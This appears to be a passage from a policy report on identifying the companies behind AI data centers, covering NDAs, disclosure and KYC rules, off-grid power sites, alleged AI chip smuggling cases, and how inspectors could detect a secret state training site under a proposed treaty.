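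An NDA with a developer may also hide less than it seems to. Officials in Rapides Parish promised secrecy to Applied Digital, which leases its campuses to tenants. If they had published everything they knew, residents would have learned the developer's name much sooner, but not necessarily the tenant's.

### Limits on nondisclosure agreements

The limits proposed or adopted by states and local governments vary a lot in strength. The four state bills were not yet law when Michigan Public described them in 2026.

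| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, Oklahoma, Kentucky and Ohio | Bans on NDAs for data centers | Bills introduced |
| Pennsylvania | A ban on NDAs for data center projects by agencies under the governor | Ordered by Governor Josh Shapiro in 2026 |
| Big Rapids Township, Michigan | Employees and elected officials may not sign NDAs on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding | Policy approved by the township's trustees |
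| Pima County, Arizona | NDAs expire 90 days before a public body votes on or approves a project | Policy updated by the county's supervisors |

Shapiro's ban took effect without a legislative vote, but it binds only the agencies he oversees, so a Pennsylvania township could still sign an NDA. A later governor could presumably withdraw the ban.

Pima County's approach answers the objection about timing and accommodates the concern about insider trading. A developer can keep the project confidential while it decides whether to go ahead, but must reveal the details three months before the vote. If the developer has no tenant by then, the county will learn only that there isn't one yet. To identify a later tenant, the policy would have to apply again when the tenant signs, possibly years after the last vote.

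Local governments can also refuse to decide on a data center until they know which company is behind it. The AI Now Institute reports that commissioners in Mooresville, North Carolina, would not support a $30 billion data center without this information. They needed no new law to refuse, though a poorer town might be less willing to risk losing the investment.

On 31 March 2026, Richard Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), asked state utility commissions, including those of Alabama and Arizona, whether companies had requested secrecy about their energy and water use, changes to the grid or other environmental effects. If so, he wanted to know how many requests there had been and who had made them, and he wanted copies of any agreements. He also asked the commissions to commit to publishing NDAs for proposed data centers, and to reply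 by 20 April.

Blumenthal complained in the letters that some NDAs hide even the names of the owner and its partners, and he cited Meta's arrangement with Blue Owl as an example of financing that obscures ownership. But he asked about resources and secrecy, not tenants. A commission could answer all his questions by sending an agreement signed by a special-purpose company, and he would still have to find out who was behind it. The letters were also requests, not subpoenas, so a commission could decline to answer.

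### Reporting by the site itself

The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 requires the operator of any data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to file a report every year, whether or not it is applying for anything. That threshold covers a site with a few hundred H100s, whereas SB 6 starts at 75 MW, enough to power almost 60,000.

The operator reports the data center's name, location and opening date, and the names of its owner and operator. It also classifies the site as "enterprise" if it serves the company that runs it, "colocation" if it houses customers' own equipment, or "co-hosting" if it gives customers access to equipment that belongs to someone else. Much of the other reported information concerns energy, water, waste heat and computing capacity.

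An official can tell from the classification whether other companies are likely to be on the site, but not which ones, because the operator of a colocation data center doesn't have to list its tenants. An official trying to find out who uses a particular building would get the name and address of the owner or operator, whom they could then ask. The public can't see those names because the EU publishes only aggregated figures from its database.

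The scheme was designed to measure energy efficiency, so it's unfair to criticise it for not tracking AI companies. It is still a useful precedent because it is compulsory, covers existing sites and requires a new report each year. Adding a line for the largest tenants would be a small change to the form, though the companies filling it in would probably consider it a larger one.

The AI Now Institute proposes that local governments require the names of all companies involved in a project, including the developer, shell companies, operators and financiers, before approving it. It also proposes that states declare that these names are not trade secrets and stop developers from using special-purpose companies to stay anonymous. Under such a rule, J5 would have had to disclose its owners to Piqua and the public before the city granted its tax abatement.

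The list for local governments omits end users, but the institute's state and federal proposals call for the names of "data center operators and/or end users". Because of the "and/or", a developer might name only the operator and argue that it had complied. If every cloud customer counted as an end user, as the institute's Palantir example suggests, Amazon might have to publish a very long list that changed every day.

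A threshold would make the duty more manageable. A government could ask only about tenants and cloud customers that use more than, say, 10 MW at a site. That is enough power for roughly 8,000 H100s, and few customers would use that much.

The federal proposal handles timing better. Companies would report before a data center opens and every year after that, and could lose their permits if they did not disclose the required information. Annual reports would show most changes of tenant within about a year, but could miss a company that rented a whole site for six months to train one model. The developer's duty to report each new lease, discussed earlier, would reveal that company if it held the lease itself.

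When a developer applies before it has a tenant, the institute advises cities to reject the application if the developer can't account for the data center's resource use. A developer can often estimate power and water use from the design, so a city that follows this advice could still approve a building before anyone knows who will use it.

### What only the cloud company knows

Suppose a cloud company leases a 100 MW building and fills it with about 77,000 H100s. It rents most of them to one AI company for two years and the rest to hundreds of customers by the hour. One of the AI company's competitors then rents the chips that the AI company was using. The building's owner, tenant and electricity account stay the same, and it may draw almost the same power. The change appears in the cloud company's contracts and billing records, and nobody else on the site has a reason to record it.

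The cloud company knows who opened the account, how many chips the customer has reserved and who pays. No utility, landlord or transformer maker could provide this information. But the customer may be a reseller with customers of its own. The cloud company can also move a customer's work from one building to another, so an official who asks about a particular site has to specify the date.

BIS, the US export control agency, proposed a KYC rule for these companies in January 2024. It would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to make sure that foreign resellers did the same. They would have had to collect information including names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with capabilities that could be used in cyberattacks.

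The comment period ended in April 2024. The proposal relied on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one, President Biden's order on AI, in January 2025. The other, from Trump's first term, was the basis for the identity checks. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule, so American cloud companies still seem to have no general legal duty to verify their customers' identities. The November 2026 chip rule partly overlaps with the proposal, but only for customers with ties to China and other arms-embargoed countries.

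Even a final version of the rule would have left a large gap for a government interested in all AI developers. Providers would have had to find out whether each customer was American, but the detailed checks applied only to foreigners. An AI company in California that rented chips in Texas would have been outside most of the rule. Providers surely know the names of domestic customers that spend hundreds of millions of dollars with them, so extending the rule to the largest ones would mostly mean reporting those names.

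### Sites that make their own power

A data center with its own gas turbines may not need a utility. *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) describes the process that leads to Batch Zero, but a site with no grid connection generally falls outside it. Texas may still require the generators to be registered, which would identify the power plant's owner or operator.

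Abbott's audit works because developers need a grid connection and he can have it denied, so he has no such leverage over a site that runs entirely off the grid. Texas policy may be pushing developers toward such sites, as Pillsbury considers projects that bring their own generation a better fit for what the governor and ERCOT want. Many of these projects will keep a grid connection as backup and so remain subject to ERCOT's oversight, but those without any connection will be missing from its records.

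Some Texas sites are in between. In a private use network, a power plant mainly serves a load next to it and uses the grid only for backup or extra power. Mondaq's *Texas and ERCOT* explains that the same entity must own or control the plant, the load and the equipment that connects them. A separate power company and data center company would first have to combine their ownership, for example in a special-purpose company that holds both. ERCOT would then deal with one company instead of two, but that company's name could be as uninformative as Laidley's.

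At many of these sites, companies that sell on-site power take the utility's place. Like utilities, they worry about being paid, so they ask for guarantees and learn who is behind the customer. They can keep the name to themselves, as Solaris apparently did with Hatchbo's parent. A utility might have to submit its contract to a state commission, where opponents could at least demand to see it.

Air permits are another public record. Gas turbines and large groups of diesel generators usually need one, like the permit at Abilene. But a permit office has no particular reason to ask about tenants, and if the permit is in the name of a special-purpose company, an official would know about as little as a turbine manufacturer about who is behind the load.

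The AI Now Institute proposes closing this gap by having states review every data center project that can use 20 MW or more, including those with behind-the-meter power. Because the review would depend on how much power a site can use, a developer could not avoid it by giving up the grid connection. A state would still need a way to stop a project that ignored the review. It could make the air or building permit conditional on a filing, much as Abbott did with the grid connection, and require the filing to name the tenant once there is one.

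## Do these duties hold when the buyer means to deceive?

J5 and Hatchbo hid a parent company by not mentioning it. If the law required them to name it, they would have to answer, refuse or lie. A truthful answer is useful, but limited to what the buyer knows, and an official can follow up a refusal. A lie is harder to deal with, and hardest when a government is lying with help from its own utility and contractors.

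The best-documented lies about end users come from the AI chip trade, where US prosecutors have brought several cases since 2025. Chips are a different product with stricter rules, so these cases are only a partial guide to sales of transformers and turbines. They do show what happens after a seller asks who the end user is.

### Two false answers about AI chips

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men with diverting AI servers to China. Super Micro Computer made the servers, and the named customer was a Southeast Asian company identified in the indictment as Company-1. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025. To get the manufacturer to approve the sales, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly supplied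 false documents naming Company-1 as the end user.

As the orders grew, the manufacturer's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. They apparently also wanted to know whether Company-1 had room for so many servers, because prosecutors say one defendant helped produce false leases for data center space. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the compliance team counted 2,107 servers during an audit in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. Some of the replicas were allegedly used again for a Commerce Department inspection.

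Two of the defendants worked for the seller. Wally Liaw was a co-founder and board member, and Steven Chang ran the Taiwan office. A KYC duty assumes that the seller wants a true answer. If the allegations are right, the compliance team wanted one, but senior colleagues were helping the customer mislead the team.

In its account, the Department of Justice doesn't explain what started the investigation, but it describes surveillance footage and messages between the defendants. A seller could not have found that evidence by reading the end-user documents more carefully.

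The third defendant, a broker called Willy Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Sun must testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang remains at large and Super Micro is not a defendant. Sun's plea establishes only his own guilt, so the account of what Liaw and Chang did is still an allegation.

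The auditors might have found it useful to ask about electricity. If each of the 2,107 servers held eight chips, a common design, running them all would take more than 20 MW, and the local utility would know whether any of Company-1's buildings had a connection that large. A missing connection would not have proved anything, since Company-1 could have said it was storing the servers until its data center was ready, but the auditors would have had an answer from someone outside the sale.

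In the second case, the named customer was American. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* reports that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The charges allege that Hsu and the company received over $50 million in transfers that originated in China. A bank that handled those transfers could have learned more about the real customer than the company that sold the chips could.

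In a related case, Commerce Department agent Fox (2025) swore in *Criminal Complaint* that a wider network had bought chips through intermediaries. They allegedly said that the chips were for customers in the United States, or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand that needed no licence. Investigators found some of the goods after receiving information on 10 May 2025 that Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse were bound for China. Two days later, agents saw people relabelling the chips there, and the Commerce Department detained the goods.

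A representative of the logistics company that leased the warehouse told agents that its orders typically gave only the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions. According to Fox's complaint against Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia, a tip and a visit exposed the shipment after the paperwork had failed to do so. The complaint contains allegations, not findings.

The Commerce Department has since relied less on customers' statements for sales to some countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that a rule announced in November requires licences for sales to five more countries. EconoTimes lists them as Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. Officials will therefore review many sales that previously depended on the seller's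 own checks.

A false answer can still help investigators. Knowingly submitting false export information is a crime under US law, so prosecutors can act on the lie itself. But a buyer that misleads a transformer maker in a domestic sale files no export information, so a new reporting duty would need its own penalty for false statements.

### What changes with heavy equipment

A dishonest buyer would find it much harder to lie about the location of a large transformer than about the location of servers. Servers can be shipped in boxes, and in the Super Micro case the real ones had allegedly left the country before the auditors arrived. If a buyer gave the manufacturer a false address for a transformer, the installation crew would find no transformer there. Moving it after installation could mean hauling 400 tons.

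This protection is weaker before installation. For example, Siemens sold four gas turbines to Technopromexport, a Russian state-owned contractor, for a power plant at Taman in southern Russia. The contractor had promised not to send them to Crimea, which was under European Union sanctions, but they turned up there in 2017. The buyer of record was a real engineering company with a plausible project, so checking its identity would not have exposed the plan to divert the turbines.

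Mobile turbines and engines can also move after installation, and a supplier that doesn't service them may never notice.

A buyer can lie more easily about what a transformer is for than about what chips are for. In a Florida case, the Department of Justice alleges that Janford Realtor, a Tampa company, acted as a front to buy Nvidia chips for export to China. Prosecutors say it had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes. A salesperson might wonder why an estate agent needed AI chips, but wouldn't wonder why a property company needed a transformer, because developers buy them for legitimate reasons.

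The red-flag rules for exporters help catch a deceptive buyer only if the lie sounds odd. A buyer can plausibly say that a transformer is for a battery factory, and inspecting the site may not expose the lie because the building may still be empty when the transformer arrives.

| False answer | AI servers | Large transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | Easy to give, since the goods can leave within days | Hard to sustain if the manufacturer installs it |
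| What it is for | Hard to make plausible, since thousands of AI chips have few uses | Easy to make plausible until the building fills with servers |
| Who runs the AI workloads | Hard to disprove by looking at the hardware | Almost impossible to disprove by looking at the hardware |

A false tenant name could go unnoticed for years because neither the contractor nor the manufacturer would have reason to doubt it. An official would be more likely to catch the lie by comparing the developer's filing with a document that someone else relied on to lend or collect money. For instance, a bank that lent against the lease needs the real tenant's name, and a cloud company needs to know whom to bill. A developer could also deceive the bank, but it would then risk losing the loan as well as being fined.

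The utility's own credit check is less useful here. It will reveal a customer that can't pay, but a well-funded tenant using a false name can pay its bills for years.

### When the government is hiding the site

Suppose a government has agreed to limit AI training and secretly builds a data center to break the agreement. Its utility orders the transformers, a state-owned contractor builds the substation, and local officials register the site under another industry. Even if the country has excellent disclosure laws that put a tenant's name on every filing, those filings go to the government that is hiding the site, and other countries see only what it chooses to share.

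The utility might not have to lie to the manufacturer, since it could truthfully name itself as the end user, but a government that wants restricted American chips may need someone else's name on the order. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official alleges that Greg Lui, who owned a California technology company, sold the Chinese government hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI technology. Prosecutors say he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries. Lui was indicted in October 2026, and the charges are unproven.

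The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, argues that sales records could help detect even a secret state project. Under its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, officials would collect several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, and compare them with the chips that owners had declared. MIRI thinks even classified programmes will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the data, so a government would not have to hand over all of it.

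This argument is reasonable for chips, because few companies make them, a large AI project needs thousands, and that many chips have little other use. The records would also cover purchases made before the treaty, when a secret project had less reason to prepare for inspectors.

A traceable sale can still lead to the wrong buyer. Supermicro's records for $2.5 billion of servers would have led an inspector to Company-1. MIRI estimates that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, and its proposal adds black-market monitoring to the sales records. According to the proposal, the records would provide only "some assurance" against secret state projects.

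The argument carries over poorly to power equipment, especially in China. Large gas turbines are the closest match to chips, because three companies based outside China make most of them. But a hidden Chinese site could instead draw electricity from the grid, which gets more than half of its power from coal. China also has the world's largest transformer industry. State Grid, the state-owned utility that serves most of the country, can buy from state-owned manufacturers, so the same government would control both companies that hold records of the sale. Chinese-made AI chips pose a similar problem, but a record of a sale of thousands of AI chips at least shows what the buyer wanted them for.

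A country that imports its transformers has less control over the records, because the foreign manufacturer has its own copy of the order and its crew may have seen the site. Another government could, if its own law allowed, ask the manufacturer for the address without going through the country under suspicion. The address would narrow the search, though the crew might have seen only a substation on an ordinary industrial estate.

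Checks on new sales also miss old equipment. Recent sales cover most of the chips that matter because chips become outdated within years, but transformers last for decades, and a government could put a data center where a large power supply already exists. MIRI suggests sending inspectors to all aluminium smelters to check that none has secretly become a data center. A search of recent transformer orders would not find a converted smelter, because the conversion would not have required a new transformer.

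MIRI also rates how useful each method would be to foreign inspectors. It considers chip sales records very useful for clusters as small as 16 H100s. It gives power monitoring the same rating only for clusters of at least 10,000 H100s, which would draw about 13 MW or more. At that size, it rates satellites just as highly. Power equipment records would therefore mostly add detail about sites large enough to find in other ways.

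### What a site visit adds

Anyone who walks into a large data center can recognize it, so a site visit can disprove a buyer's false statement about how the equipment is used. Without a visit, the manufacturer might keep that statement on file for the life of the transformer.

Auditors also made a visit in the Super Micro case, but replicas that looked right allegedly fooled them, because they were only checking that certain servers were still in a warehouse. If an inspector is looking for a hidden data center and the owner says the building is a smelter, the inspector can ask to see it making aluminium, and a working smelter is much harder to imitate than a server. Prosecutors also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, according to the summary of the indictment, so neither the seller nor the buyer should choose the inspector.

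Equipment orders could help inspectors decide where to look, but only in combination with other information. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country's utilities have bought 10,000 large transformers and that 20 of them supply one secret campus. An inspector who picks 500 purchase records at random has about a 64% chance of including at least one of the 20. But those records would look like any other utility purchase, so the inspector would have to visit all 500 locations to be sure of recognising the campus. With only 50 visits, the chance of reaching it drops to about 10%.

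Using satellite images or a worker's tip to choose which addresses to visit first could improve those odds. Finding a false address would also be informative, because the utility would have to explain where the 400-ton transformer is.

At a declared site, the transformer order can show how much load to look for. Say a company declares 40 MW of AI servers, but the manufacturer's records list three 100 MVA transformers, one of them a spare. The other two could supply about 200 MW. The company may have a legitimate reason, such as a planned second phase. An inspector can check whether the extra halls are empty and compare the electricity meter reading with the declared load.

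| Check | Buyer answers truthfully | Private buyer lies | Government conceals the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer asks the buyer | Works if the buyer knows | Leaves a false statement that prosecutors may be able to use | The utility can truthfully name itself |
| Developer reports the tenant | Works once there is a tenant | Needs comparison with a bank's or cloud company's records | Informs only the government that is hiding the site |
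| Manufacturer's crew visits | Confirms the address | Exposes a false address, and sometimes a false use | Helps outsiders only if the manufacturer is foreign and can talk |
| Independent inspector visits | Confirms the use | Exposes a false use | Exposes the site if the government lets the inspector in |

Even a successful visit may not reveal who uses the compute if a cloud company runs the site. The inspector would still need that company's customer records, and could interview the people who work at the site. MIRI's proposal points out that a data center depends on many people, including operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors. A government that keeps false records still needs all of them to stay silent.

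Inspectors would also have to move quickly. By MIRI's figures, 10,000 H100s could reach its treaty's limit on computation for a training run in about 28 hours. If a visit took a month to arrange, the training could be over by then, though the building and its power supply would still be there. A government could also refuse the visit. Other countries would then have to decide how to respond without knowing what was inside, but they could keep watching the site by satellite.
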